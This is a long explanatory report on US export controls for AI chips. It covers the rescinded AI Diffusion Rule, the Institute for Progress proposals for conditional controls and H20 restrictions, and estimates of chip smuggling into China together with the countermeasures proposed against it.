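# The Institute for Progress on replacing the AI Diffusion Rule

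## What did the AI Diffusion Rule do, and why was it rescinded?

The Institute for Progress (IFP) is a Washington think tank that works on innovation policy. Between March and December 2025, it published several proposals for how the United States should control exports of AI chips. That year, the Commerce Department dropped the AI Diffusion Rule, a system of export controls, without having a replacement ready.

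An export license is the government's permission to send a particular item to a particular buyer abroad. Most goods can leave the United States without one. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the president regulate exports for national security and foreign policy reasons, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, administers the controls. BIS keeps a list of controlled items, decides which destinations need a license for each, and investigates violations. It can also create a license exception, which lets an exporter ship without applying if the sale meets stated conditions. The controls still apply after an item leaves the country, so a resale from Malaysia to China can need a US license. They also apply to chips made in foreign factories with US technology, which includes nearly all advanced AI chips.

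AI chips are on the list because training and running large AI models takes a great deal of computing power, or compute, which thousands of specialized processors supply. The Nvidia H100 is the usual unit of comparison. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes the aim as limiting Chinese companies' access to the compute they need for frontier models, whether for military or civilian use.

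BIS began requiring licenses for the most powerful AI chips going to China in October 2022. Nvidia then designed versions for the Chinese market that fell just below the thresholds. In October 2023, BIS changed the thresholds to cover those chips and extended the license requirement to more than 40 other countries and to companies with Chinese parents, wherever they operate. Most of the world stayed outside these controls, so a company in Malaysia or India could order as many H100s as Nvidia would sell it.

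### How the rule worked

BIS (2025) published the AI Diffusion Rule, formally the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, on January 15, 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. It was an interim final rule, which an agency can put into effect before considering public comments. The rule took effect on January 13, but exporters did not have to comply until May 15.

Its starting point was a license requirement for the most powerful chips to every destination in the world. The regulatory text, which the policy archive AGORA keeps as AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), then softened that requirement by country. Commentators soon called the three resulting groups tiers:

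- **Tier 1** was the United States and 18 close partners: Australia, Canada, Japan, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and ten members of the European Union.
- **Tier 3** was China, including Hong Kong and Macau, and the other countries under a US arms embargo.
- **Tier 2** was everyone else.

A company's headquarters counted as well as its location. The Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese firm was a Tier 3 buyer.

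BIS measured quantities in total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of those operations. An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800. BIS capped each Tier 2 country at 790 million TPP for 2025 through 2027, or roughly 50,000 H100s. It would normally approve license applications below the cap, and its policy was to deny those above it. A government that gave Washington assurances could have its country's cap raised by up to 100%.

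The low processing performance (LPP) exception exempted small orders from the license requirement, letting any one company outside Tier 3 receive up to 26.9 million TPP a year. The White House put that at about 1,700 advanced chips, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025). BIS counted only licensed chips toward the country caps, so a country could receive LPP shipments in addition to its cap. IFP later singled out this provision for criticism.

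Large data center operators had a separate route. If they met security standards, BIS would approve them once and they could then import chips without a license for each shipment. The approval came in two forms:

- A "universal" approval was open to companies headquartered in Tier 1. The holder could build almost anywhere outside Tier 3, but could place no more than 25% of its AI computing power outside Tier 1, and had to keep its share in any single Tier 2 country below 7%.
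- A "national" approval was open to companies from Tier 2 as well and covered one country at a time. It allowed the equivalent of up to 320,000 advanced chips through 2027, over six times the ordinary cap for a whole country.

The rule also controlled model weights, the numerical parameters that a model learns in training. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model. For the first time, BIS required a license to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, with a presumption of denial for companies headquartered outside Tier 1. The rule did not cover models with public weights or closed models less capable than the best public one, so the threshold would have risen as open models improved.

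An order of 1,000 H100s, about 15.8 million TPP, shows how the parts fit together.

A German cloud company in Frankfurt would have needed no license, but it would have had to sign a one-time certificate promising, among other things, not to pass the chips to a buyer outside Tier 1 without permission. The exporter would have had to file that certificate with BIS only if the buyer's total reached 253 million TPP, about 16,000 H100s.

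An Indian company would not have needed a license either, because the order fits under the LPP limit. The exporter would have had to collect a certificate, notify BIS before shipping (required from 3.2 million TPP, about 200 H100s) and send BIS a copy of the certificate within 30 days of shipping. The buyer could then have bought about 700 more chips that year without a license. A second order of 1,000 would have needed one, which BIS would normally have granted while India was below its cap.

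Under the rule, a Chinese company or its subsidiary in Malaysia would have needed a license and should have expected a refusal, as before.

So the new burden fell mostly on companies planning large data centers in Tier 2 countries.

### Complaints and defense

The bluntest complaint about the rule's complexity came from BIS itself, under the new administration. In a statement quoted in Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*, the agency called the rule "overly complex, overly bureaucratic" and likely to "stymie American innovation". The complaint has some merit. The rule ran to 41 pages of the Federal Register and amended ten parts of the export regulations, and an exporter had to work out each customer's location, parent company and past purchases before knowing which provision applied.

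Partner governments objected to their ranking. Tier 1 excluded 17 of the European Union's 27 members, including Poland and Portugal, both NATO allies. It also excluded India, Israel, Singapore and Switzerland. EU officials feared that the rule would limit access to chips they needed. It was also hard to defend letting Germany buy chips freely while restricting Poland, since both belong to the EU's single market.

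The commercial complaint was that countries subject to the rule's caps would buy elsewhere. Mondaq (2025) reported that American AI companies argued the rule could weaken US competitiveness. Gayed (2026), in the investor newsletter *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)*, wrote that the rule had driven allied governments to negotiate with non-US suppliers. The size of any loss is hard to judge because BIS shelved the rule before exporters had to comply.

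The main argument for the rule was that it left fewer ways for chips to reach China. Under the 2023 controls, a front company in a country without a license requirement could buy large numbers of chips and resell them, and BIS might never learn of the first sale. A worldwide license requirement would have let BIS record and cap the larger purchases. The LPP exception for smaller purchases weakened this argument somewhat, since a smuggler with several front companies could have used the allowance several times over. The rule's designers also wanted to keep most AI data centers in the United States and allied countries. When news of the repeal came, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation defended the framework as "an important step forward" in a statement by MacKenzie, quoted in *Commerce to Repeal AI Export Controls, Hints at Replacement*.

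### The announcement of May 2025

BIS announced the end of the rule on May 13, 2025, two days before exporters had to start complying. Some accounts give May 12 because BIS issued two versions of the press release, a web page released on May 13 and a linked PDF dated May 12. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, compared the two in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026). They also differ in a word that later mattered. Commerce "announced" a rescission in the web version and "initiated" one in the PDF.

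In the release, BIS said it had instructed its enforcement officials not to enforce the rule. It promised to formalize the rescission with a notice in the Federal Register and to issue a replacement. It gave no date for the replacement and did not outline its contents, though Commerce had spoken of "a much simpler rule". BIS said it was rescinding the rule to keep the United States at the forefront of AI, and it called the previous administration's policies "ill-conceived and counterproductive".

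On the same day BIS issued three guidance documents, which Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* (2025) lists:

- Guidance to industry on diversion, meaning the movement of chips to prohibited buyers, set out warning signs and the checks that sellers should make on new customers.
- A policy statement on AI training warned that a sale, or even cloud access, might need a license if the supplier knew that the chips would train models for Chinese military-intelligence or weapons purposes.
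- Guidance on advanced Chinese chips, including Huawei's Ascend line, warned that BIS considered them likely products of export violations, so that companies using them might break US law themselves.

All three shifted work from BIS's licensing staff to sellers, who now had to check their customers more carefully, but none imposed a cap. Morrison Foerster's *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies* treats the added diligence and the opening to Tier 2 countries as two parts of one policy.

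### The rule's legal status since

BIS still treated the older controls as binding. Exports to China, to the more than 40 other countries covered in 2023, and to Chinese-owned companies elsewhere still needed licenses. Because BIS was not enforcing the Diffusion Rule, an independent buyer in Malaysia or India could order 1,000 or 100,000 H100s without a license, cap or certificate, as in 2023. The seller still had to refuse if it knew that the chips were going on to China.

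The AI Diffusion Rule replaced the older license requirement for the most powerful chips with a worldwide one. It also narrowed the provision on Chinese-owned companies abroad to a weaker class of chips, because the worldwide requirement covered the rest. Once BIS stopped enforcing the worldwide requirement, someone reading the regulations literally could doubt whether any provision still being enforced stopped Nvidia from selling its best chips to a Chinese firm's subsidiary in Malaysia. This doubt probably led to the dispute described in Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026). On May 31, 2026, BIS confirmed that such sales needed a license, while Trump administration officials disputed that there had ever been a gap.

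Commerce did not publish the promised Federal Register notice. In November 2025, Senator Elizabeth Warren asked GAO whether the press release counted as a rule under the Congressional Review Act, which requires agencies to send new rules to Congress before they take effect. Commerce replied that it had only begun a rescission and that the AI Diffusion Rule remained in the Code of Federal Regulations. On May 12, 2026, GAO agreed that the rescission was not final. But it found that a blanket order not to enforce a regulation is itself a rule, and that Commerce should have submitted that order to Congress.

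GAO's decision did not require BIS to start enforcing the rule, but shipments that BIS had told exporters it would ignore were still technically violations. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) noted that the statute of limitations is five years and advised companies to keep checking their transactions against the rule.

The formal rescission came 18 months after the announcement. BIS sent a draft replacement for White House review in February 2026 and withdrew it in March. On November 19, 2026, it published an interim final rule on remote access to advanced chips, effective the same day, which also removed most of the AI Diffusion Rule from the regulations. According to Gayed, BIS removed the LPP exception, the Tier 1 exception, the special approvals for data centers and the control on model weights. It kept an exception for chip manufacturing and the worldwide reach of the controls over foreign-made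 chips. It also restored the older country-based license requirements in writing, according to Morrison Foerster, and added five countries to them. The five include Malaysia but not India, so most buyers in Malaysia now need a license that they had not needed in practice before.

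## What did IFP want in place of the rule, and why?

IFP does not appear to have published a position for or against the rescission. It made its most detailed proposals while the AI Diffusion Rule was still due to take effect, and wrote several of them as amendments to it. They show what IFP wanted from chip controls, but they were not a response to the events of May 2025. Four texts matter here:

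- In March 2025, IFP (2025) answered a White House request for ideas for an AI Action Plan. One of its six sections dealt with export controls.
- In mid-April, IFP published *The H20 Problem*, about a pending sale of Nvidia chips to China.
- Burga, in *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, turned the main March proposal into draft regulatory text. Burga is a technology fellow at IFP. The essay is undated, but it treats the rule as current law.
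- In December 2025, seven months after the rescission was announced, IFP advised the Commerce Department on the American AI Exports Program, which promotes US chips, models and software abroad.

The earlier texts criticize parts of the rule but don't oppose it as a whole. In March, IFP called the LPP exception a likely "weak link" and did not ask BIS to drop the rest of the rule. Burga praised one provision as progress, the requirement that companies seeking a "national" data center approval be able to verify that their chips stayed in the intended country. But he named Poland, Iceland, Turkey and Colombia as restricted countries that could safely receive more secure chips, which suggests that he thought the rule reached too far. By December, IFP mentioned the rule only in a footnote, listing it with two other measures against remote use of chips by Chinese companies and noting that none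 was in place. IFP probably wanted to fix the rule while it existed and accepted its absence afterward.

### The case against broad bans

IFP started from the view that chips are the main US advantage. In March, it called access to them the "largest moat" between American and Chinese AI capabilities. It cited Liang Wenfeng, founder of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, who had said his company's problem was the embargo on high-end chips, never funding.

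IFP did not think the United States should keep widening its bans. BIS had extended them beyond China to the countries smugglers passed through because it could not control where chips went after export. In its filed submission, IFP stated as fact that this costs American companies sales in the short term and, over a longer period, gives foreign buyers a reason to find other suppliers and foreign manufacturers a reason to design products without American parts. The version on its website is more cautious. There, IFP wrote that broad bans "could come at a cost".

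IFP also objected that, although a ban makes chips harder to obtain, an H100 smuggled into China works as well there as anywhere else. It wanted BIS to use its rules to get companies to build chips that would be easier to detect if diverted, or less useful to their new owners.

### How conditional export controls work

IFP's name for this approach was conditional export controls. As IFP and Burga described it, the process would run as follows:

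1. BIS learns of a problem, such as large-scale smuggling through a particular country.
2. It tightens the restrictions on chips going there.
3. In the same rule, it exempts chips with security features that address the problem.
4. A chip company that wants to keep its sales builds those features into its products and shows BIS that they work.
5. BIS approves the design, and the company can export it on the earlier, looser terms.

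Under the usual approach BIS stops after the second step.

Export controls already depend on a product's technical characteristics, since BIS restricts only chips above certain performance levels. Burga went further by proposing that BIS set conditions no current product meets and let companies work out how to meet them. Nvidia quickly redesigned its chips to fit the 2022 thresholds, which gives some reason to think this could work. IFP wanted to direct the same commercial incentive toward security.

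Burga considered requiring security features on every exported chip instead. He thought this was reasonable for location verification, which uses functions that advanced chips already have, but feared that a general mandate would force companies to install mechanisms that still needed years of research.

IFP cited encryption as a precedent. In 2016, BIS exempted sensitive data from its normal export restrictions if the sender encrypted it to a high standard. Consultants then advised companies to adopt the standard because it simplified compliance. The State Department later added a similar exemption to its rules for military technology, the International Traffic in Arms Regulations. According to IFP, all major US cloud providers now offer services that meet the standard and advertise the fact.

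The precedent shows that BIS has the legal authority to write such a condition and that companies will respond to one. It is weaker evidence that the idea would work for chips. Strong encryption was a mature technology in 2016, so BIS could specify exactly what it required. Encryption also prevents a thief from reading a stolen file, whereas location verification doesn't prevent a smuggled chip from running. The exporter may find out that the chip is missing, but someone then has to act on that information.

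### The LPP loophole and IFP's fix

IFP proposed applying the idea first to the LPP exception, which allowed each company about 1,700 chips a year. To show the exception's weakness, IFP described a smuggler with 60 shell companies in countries such as Malaysia and Singapore. If each ordered its full allowance, the smuggler would get 102,000 H100s, as many chips as the largest data centers then under construction would hold. Burga valued one company's allowance at $42.5 million, so the whole purchase would have cost about $2.6 billion. Setting up a shell company online took hours or days and cost as little as a few thousand dollars.

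The example assumes that sellers would not notice 60 new customers with no business history, each ordering the maximum. IFP replied that smugglers were already doing roughly this.

Burga proposed that BIS define a group of "Restricted LPP Destinations" and lower the annual allowance there from 1,700 chips per company to 200. Companies there could still receive up to 1,700 if the chips beyond the first 200 had approved safeguards. His list covered two country groups that BIS had restricted in 2023 over national security and missile technology concerns, plus India, Indonesia, Malaysia, the Philippines, Singapore and Thailand. He added those six because modeling indicated that they might be diversion hotspots.

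Under Burga's amendment, an Indian company that wanted 1,000 H100s could have bought only 200 ordinary ones under the LPP exception, rather than all 1,000. The other 800 would have needed either a "High Security" certification or a license.

To earn the certification, a chip would have needed at least one of two kinds of safeguard:

- **Oversight.** The exporter and BIS could check regularly, for example once a month, that the chip had not moved to a prohibited destination. Companies could apply on this basis 60 days after BIS published the rule.
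- **Enforcement.** The chip would lose much of its value for prohibited uses, especially training. It might need a renewable operating license, for instance, or have slow connections to other chips. Because these mechanisms needed more development, applications would open after ten months.

Either kind would have had to resist tampering, and a smuggler's cost of defeating it would have had to rise with the number of chips. Exporters would have had to report any evidence that someone had defeated the safeguards, and BIS could then have revoked the certification.

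Burga argued that the plan carried little security risk because it only added restrictions. If no company applied for certification, fewer chips would reach the listed countries without a license. If smugglers defeated a certified safeguard, the United States would be no worse off than under the existing 1,700-chip allowance.

The lower cap alone would have been a modest obstacle to smugglers. With an allowance of 200, the same 60 shell companies could have obtained 12,000 chips, and a smuggler would have needed 510 companies to reach 102,000. The additional 450 might have cost a million dollars or two, which is little compared with a $2.6 billion purchase. Running so many companies without attracting attention would have been a bigger burden than the expense. But exporters had to notify BIS in advance only of LPP shipments of about 200 H100s or more, so orders just under the new cap would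 not have required notice. Much of the plan's value therefore depended on whether companies would make and buy the certified chips.

### Memory bandwidth and the H20

IFP wanted no conditional exemption for China itself. Burga thought a determined government could defeat any safeguard on a chip in its possession, and he ruled out exporting even certified chips to China or Russia. IFP's other March proposal was simply to extend the ban on sales to China.

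It concerned the H20, which Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. BIS measured chips mainly by processing speed, and the H20's total processing performance was only about 2,400, or 15% of an H100's. But processing speed matters most in training. During inference, when a finished model writes an answer, the chip must repeatedly read the model's parameters from memory, and the speed of that reading, called memory bandwidth, often limits how fast the model can write. The H20 could read 4.0 terabytes per second, compared with 3.35 for the H100. IFP, relying on the research firm SemiAnalysis, put the H20 about 20% ahead of the H100 at inference.

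IFP argued that inference had become part of building advanced models as well as using them. Reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 gave better answers when they used more computing power on each question. Developers were also using existing models to generate training data for new ones. Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scored attempts at a task, also requires the model to produce large amounts of output.

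In March, IFP proposed restricting any data center chip packaged with high-bandwidth memory that supplied more than 2 terabytes per second, at a time when the best Chinese chip reached 1.6. This threshold would have covered the H20 but let Nvidia sell chips only slightly better than those China could make. It would also have gone out of date as Chinese chips improved. A month later, IFP asked BIS for controls that the agency could update regularly, and suggested two designs. BIS could add memory bandwidth to its existing performance measures, which would make later changes easy. Or it could restrict every data center chip packaged with memory that already needed a license when sold separately, which would be simpler because the definitions already existed.

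#### The $16 billion order

By then, ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had reportedly ordered at least $16 billion worth of H20s, a sale IFP wanted to stop. IFP calculated that, at about $12,000 each, the order came to about 1.3 million chips, more than six times the number in Colossus, then the largest AI computing cluster. It would have more than doubled China's stock of H20s.

IFP argued that BIS could block the sale without a new rule. Existing regulations prohibited exports for use in a Chinese "supercomputer", which BIS defined as a system capable of 200 petaflops (200 quadrillion calculations per second) at 32-bit precision within 41,600 cubic feet. IFP calculated that about 2,700 H20s would exceed that performance threshold and occupy only about 15,300 cubic feet. To comply, the three buyers would have had to divide their chips among nearly 500 small clusters. Companies building AI data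 centers have strong reasons to connect their chips in large clusters instead, because these train models more efficiently.

IFP used the H20's speed in Nvidia's reduced-precision TF32 format. This part of the argument holds up well even with the lower speed IFP gave for full 32-bit arithmetic. The limit would then be about 4,500 chips, and the order would still fill more than 290 clusters.

IFP's evidence of a past violation was weaker. Tencent had indicated that it used H20s for its Hunyuan-Large model. IFP estimated that training the model on a cluster below the limit would have taken four to nine months, and concluded that Tencent had probably used a larger one. But a footnote to that estimate gives 67 to 151 days (about two to five months), and Tencent had not disclosed how long the training took. Tencent's instructions mentioning H20s also covered only fine-tuning, a later and smaller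 stage of training, though IFP cited an independent analysis to support the broader claim that Tencent trained the model on H20s.

IFP thought Chinese companies could not have bought enough chips from Huawei instead. It expected Huawei's newest chip, the Ascend 910C, to reach about 60% of the H100's inference performance, and estimated that Huawei had stockpiled enough components to make around one million 910Cs.

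IFP also argued that blocking the order would cost Nvidia little, because the company could sell every chip it was able to make, and the production capacity would go to American and allied buyers instead. This is hard to reconcile with the March submission, in which IFP listed weaker American companies among the harms of broad bans. If Nvidia had more customers than chips, it would have lost few sales to a ban in the short term, and the main argument for conditional controls outside China would have been the longer-term risk that foreign buyers would turn to other suppliers.

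Shortly after IFP published the piece, Nvidia disclosed that the government had told it that H20 exports violated the supercomputer restriction. IFP added a note saying that its first recommendation, a letter from BIS to stop the sale, was no longer necessary, but IFP still called for a general rule on inference chips.

### Guardrails in the AI Exports Program

President Trump created the American AI Exports Program by executive order in July 2025. Groups of companies would propose packages of chips, models, applications and security measures for foreign customers, and the government would support selected packages with financing, diplomacy and faster export licensing. IFP's December response was mostly about making the program succeed commercially, but IFP also asked Commerce to set baseline security requirements for packages that gave foreign countries direct access to large amounts of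 compute:

- Companies would submit plans for physical security, cybersecurity and the vetting of staff.
- They would certify that customers would use the equipment only for approved commercial purposes.
- The hardware would stay at the approved site, and companies would keep records of where it was.
- They would tell BIS about changes of ownership and any sign of diversion.
- BIS could inspect the sites and the records.

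For high-risk destinations, IFP suggested stricter cybersecurity standards and location verification on the chips. It also suggested that the US government consider requiring the partner government to act against smuggling.

One reason for the guardrails was commercial. IFP thought Washington might impose new export controls as AI became more useful to militaries, and a sudden change could leave a project half-finished. A data center that already met strict standards would be more likely to qualify under any new rule. IFP also preferred cloud services run by American companies to outright chip sales, because the operator could check its customers and cut off access.

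The guardrails mattered even more because IFP wanted the program to concentrate on countries where American and Chinese companies were competing, including Indonesia, Thailand and the Philippines. All three had been on Burga's list of restricted destinations. IFP acknowledged that Southeast Asia was a major route for chips to China but considered avoiding the region a "strategic error".

### Would the idea work without the rule?

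Once BIS stopped enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule, Nvidia had little reason to seek a certification exempting its sales to countries such as Malaysia, because the rule no longer restricted those sales.

BIS could still have offered easier access to more secure chips to the countries that remained under the 2023 controls. But the six countries Burga had added as possible diversion hotspots were outside those controls, so BIS would have had no such incentive to offer where he thought smuggling was most likely.

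IFP's general scheme is a partial answer, because it begins with a new restriction and then adds the exemption. BIS could have applied both to Malaysia at once. In 2025, however, that would have meant asking the administration to restrict countries it had just released from a rule it considered too burdensome.

The December proposals depended less on restrictions. A company that needed no license would gain nothing from faster licensing, but it might still accept location verification in return for government financing or diplomatic help.

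The rules changed again in November 2026, when BIS extended its license requirements to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exclusion for qualifying American-owned buyers, according to Morrison Foerster. The first four countries were on Burga's list, so a conditional exemption would again offer them a benefit. It would also be riskier than his original plan, which would have tightened an existing allowance. An exemption from the new license requirement would loosen a control, so more chips could get through if a safeguard failed.

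Burga's amendment would also have made the existing rule more complicated, when Commerce wanted a simpler one. It would have added a list of countries, a second allowance and a certification process.

Burga's proposal answered part of this objection by having BIS approve each chip design once, instead of reviewing every shipment as it did under an existing exception for less powerful chips. Manufacturers would have to prove that their safeguards worked, and the Defense Department and the National Institute of Standards and Technology could help BIS judge the evidence. Since few companies design advanced AI chips, most exporters would only have to check whether a model was on the approved list. Burga wanted BIS to set security goals and use its discretion, because precise specifications would be hard to write in advance. As a result, a manufacturer might spend heavily on a feature without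 knowing whether BIS would accept it.

In December, IFP wanted exports below a certain number of chips per customer per year to remain "minimally restricted", so that American companies could enter new markets quickly. It did not give the number. A per-customer allowance has the same weakness as the LPP exception, because a smuggler with 60 shell companies could use it 60 times.

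## How did IFP propose to stop chip smuggling?

In arguing for conditional export controls, IFP assumed that smugglers were moving large numbers of chips to China. The fullest evidence came from *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025). Tim Fist is IFP's director of emerging technology policy, and Erich Grunewald is a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, another think tank. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), where Fist is also an adjunct fellow, published the paper in June 2025. CNAS attributes the views in its papers to their authors alone.

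IFP made its own proposals in its March 2025 submission to the White House, and they overlap heavily with the paper's. Both include location checks on exported chips, more money for BIS, and rewards for people who report violations.

### How many chips smugglers moved

Grunewald and Fist estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. Nobody had counted the chips, so they extrapolated from scattered reports, and the estimate's reliability depends on how good those reports are.

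Much of the evidence came from journalists. Six news outlets had independently reported large-scale smuggling, including orders worth $103 million and $120 million. In early 2025, authorities in Singapore arrested three people suspected of misstating the final destination of servers worth $390 million. The founder of a Chinese start-up guessed there were more than 100,000 H100s in China.

The $120 million order reported by The Information shows how smugglers worked. A company in eastern China asked a broker in Malaysia for about 2,400 H100s. The broker helped it set up a Malaysian shell company with a website and an email address, then rented space in a local data center so that any Nvidia inspectors would find the chips where they were supposed to be. Some weeks later the chips went to China.

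Grunewald and Fist also searched three Chinese online marketplaces for H100s and H200s. They found 57 listings for servers and 75 for individual cards. Where sellers said how much stock they had, the server listings averaged about 1,200 chips and the card listings about 400. Applying those averages to all 132 listings gives just under 100,000 chips. But only one of the sites showed stock figures, and not for every listing. Because of this, and because some listings were probably fake, the search is better evidence that a market existed than of its size.

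To combine all this, they ran a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeatedly draws a value for each uncertain quantity from a plausible range and records how the results spread out. They modeled two routes:

- Shell companies buy small batches from resellers and pass them to sellers in China. The model assumed 38 to 150 sellers, each moving 17 to 1,000 chips a month.
- Cloud companies in South and Southeast Asia act as fronts and buy directly from server makers. The model assumed one to ten such companies, each buying 10,000 to 100,000 chips a year and diverting 40% to 99% of them.

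They gave a 75% chance that only the shell company route was in large-scale use, a 20% chance that both routes were, and a 5% chance that the whole framework was wrong.

The result depends mostly on how many chips each seller sold. The logarithmic midpoints of the two ranges, about 75 sellers and 130 chips a month each, give roughly 117,000 chips a year, close to the published median. But the bottom of the sales range, 17 chips a month, was the average Grunewald and Fist drew from news reports. At that rate, 75 sellers would have sold about 15,000 chips a year. They extended the range upward because journalists had found single deals of 2,000 to 4,800 chips and some sellers with monthly orders in the hundreds. They acknowledged that journalists are most likely to hear about large deals, and that the model probably understates the difficulties of smuggling because it focuses on how smuggling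 could succeed.

There is therefore good evidence that smugglers moved tens of thousands of chips, but much weaker evidence that they moved more than 100,000. In 2023, the same two researchers had estimated a 50% chance that more than 12,500 chips would be smuggled in 2024 if smugglers made a concerted effort. Their new median estimate was 11 times that number.

Even 140,000 smuggled chips would only have supplemented China's supply. Grunewald and Fist calculated that smuggled chips made up 1% to 40% of the training compute China acquired in 2024, with a median of 10%. The rest came from H20s that Nvidia sold legally and from Huawei's chips. Grunewald and Fist expected the smuggled share to grow because the United States had restricted the H20 in April 2025.

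### Nvidia's answer

Nvidia had responded to earlier reports by saying it insisted that customers and partners "strictly adhere to all export control restrictions". It also said that illicit trade "would be a burden on our business, not a benefit". Grunewald and Fist quote both statements, neither of which addresses how many chips were reaching China.

IFP thought Nvidia and its partners had little reason to find out whether their chips were being smuggled. An exporter faces criminal penalties only for a willful violation, so a company that does the minimum checks is safer not knowing more. Nvidia also sells most of its AI chips to companies that build servers, such as Supermicro, and those servers can pass through several distributors before reaching a user. Supermicro has said that it follows all US export control requirements.

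On December 3, 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it", according to Mollman (2026), in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*. Huang maintained that Nvidia had complied with the export controls. He blamed a "very complicated" supply chain, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling* (2026). His testimony makes it hard to dismiss smuggling as a rumor, but it doesn't help determine whether the number of smuggled chips is closer to 15,000 or 140,000.

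### Checking where a chip is

In March 2025, IFP named geolocation as the first safeguard that could earn a chip easier export terms. The method that Grunewald and Fist considered most promising measures how long a chip takes to answer a message:

1. A trusted server in a known place sends the chip a challenge, such as a random number.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored in its hardware and sends it back.
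3. The server checks the signature, which identifies the chip, and notes how long the reply took.

Because the number is random, nobody can prepare the reply in advance.

Suppose a server in Singapore receives a valid reply from a chip 10 milliseconds after contacting it. If the signal took the same time in each direction, each leg took 5 milliseconds. Light travels through optical fiber at about 200,000 km per second, or 1,000 km in 5 milliseconds, so the chip must be within 1,000 km of Singapore. No part of mainland China is that close.

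The same reply to a server in Hanoi would prove much less, because the Chinese city of Nanning is only a little over 300 km away and a chip there could reply in time. A buyer in northern Vietnam would need a nearby server and a much faster reply to show that its chips had not crossed the border.

A smuggler can make a chip look farther away by delaying its reply but can't easily make it look closer. A relay in Singapore that forwarded the challenge to Shenzhen would still have to wait for the answer to come back. Using radio links, which are faster than fiber, would stretch the 1,000 km limit to about 1,500 km, still well short of mainland China.

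A fast reply can show that a chip is outside China, but a slow one doesn't prove that it's inside. Cables don't run in straight lines, and every piece of network equipment adds some delay, so a slow reply might only mean that the connection is bad. A chip that doesn't reply at all might be in China, switched off or broken.

The location check also depends on the key staying secret. If a smuggler extracted it, a computer in Singapore could answer while the chip ran in China. IFP acknowledged in its March submission that leading chips were "very vulnerable to invasive physical attacks". It proposed that either DARPA (the Defense Department's research agency) or the department's Microelectronics Commons program run a prize competition for tamper-resistant chip and server enclosures.

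A chip's location also doesn't show who is using it. A Chinese developer can rent chips in Malaysia over the internet, and those chips will pass every check. Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, cited reports of such remote use in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand in his opening statement at the December hearing (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

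For ordinary smuggling, the check's main advantage over inspections is that it is easier to repeat. In the Malaysian case, an inspector who visited during the first few weeks would have found all 2,400 H100s. Under Grunewald and Fist's plan, Nvidia would have added the feature through a firmware update, asked the buyer to verify the chips within a month of shipping, and required further checks afterward. The chips would have stopped passing once they left for China. By then it would have been too late to recover them, but Nvidia and BIS would have known which chips were missing and who had bought them.

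That last step requires a record of ownership. Grunewald and Fist therefore proposed that anyone moving or selling more than 100 controlled chips abroad within three months should report the serial numbers and the new owner to BIS. They thought BIS could require this under its existing authority, and they drafted the text of the requirement.

IFP also suggested that BIS make regular location checks a condition of export licenses. This would have worked only where exporters needed a license. Since May 2025, they had not needed one in practice to ship to Malaysia or Singapore, and smugglers were moving chips through both countries.

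### More money and more informants for BIS

BIS had few people to follow up when chips went missing. According to Grunewald and Fist, one export control officer covered all of Southeast Asia and Australasia. BIS spent about $55 million on enforcement in 2024, while smugglers probably made about $140 million in profit from just three reported cases. BIS reportedly could not conduct investigations inside China.

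In March, IFP made four proposals to strengthen the agency, all of which needed action by Congress.

IFP's simplest proposal was to grant BIS the additional $32 million it had requested for fiscal year 2025. IFP argued that this would bring a very large return for about a quarter of the cost of one F-35 fighter jet. By June, the White House was asking to raise the BIS budget from $191 million to $313 million for 2026. Grunewald and Fist supported the request and argued that penalties could cover the increase. They calculated that fines for smuggling 2,100 H100s a year would be enough.

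IFP also wanted BIS to be able to charge fees for some export license applications, an idea it took from the House Foreign Affairs Committee. Fees would raise money without adding to the federal deficit. IFP gave the example of the existing exception for less powerful chips. A fee there would make exporters pay for the reviews their shipments require, but would raise nothing from sales that BIS doesn't review.

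IFP proposed rewarding whistleblowers, because brokers, warehouse staff and salespeople may know about smuggling operations that BIS would need years to uncover. Penalties on violators would fund the rewards, as in a similar program at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The SEC pays informants 10% to 30% of the penalty and has awarded more than $2.2 billion since 2011. A bipartisan Senate bill introduced in April 2025 would have created such a program for chip smuggling. Grunewald and Fist wanted the program to be open to foreigners, since most violations probably happen abroad.

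IFP's remaining proposal was to let private individuals sue violators on the government's behalf and keep part of the penalty. Cases could then go ahead even if the government had no staff to pursue them. The False Claims Act already allows such suits, called qui tam lawsuits, against people who defraud the government. They made up about 70% of cases under the act in fiscal year 2022 and brought in about 90% of the $2.2 billion recovered.

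Private lawsuits would probably deter careless American sellers more than smugglers. A shell company in Malaysia is unlikely to have any assets left by the time a court rules against it. But a large server maker can pay, so the risk of a lawsuit would give it a reason to vet new customers more carefully. Rewards for tips partly have the same problem, because the money has to come from a penalty that the government can collect.

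### The industry's objections

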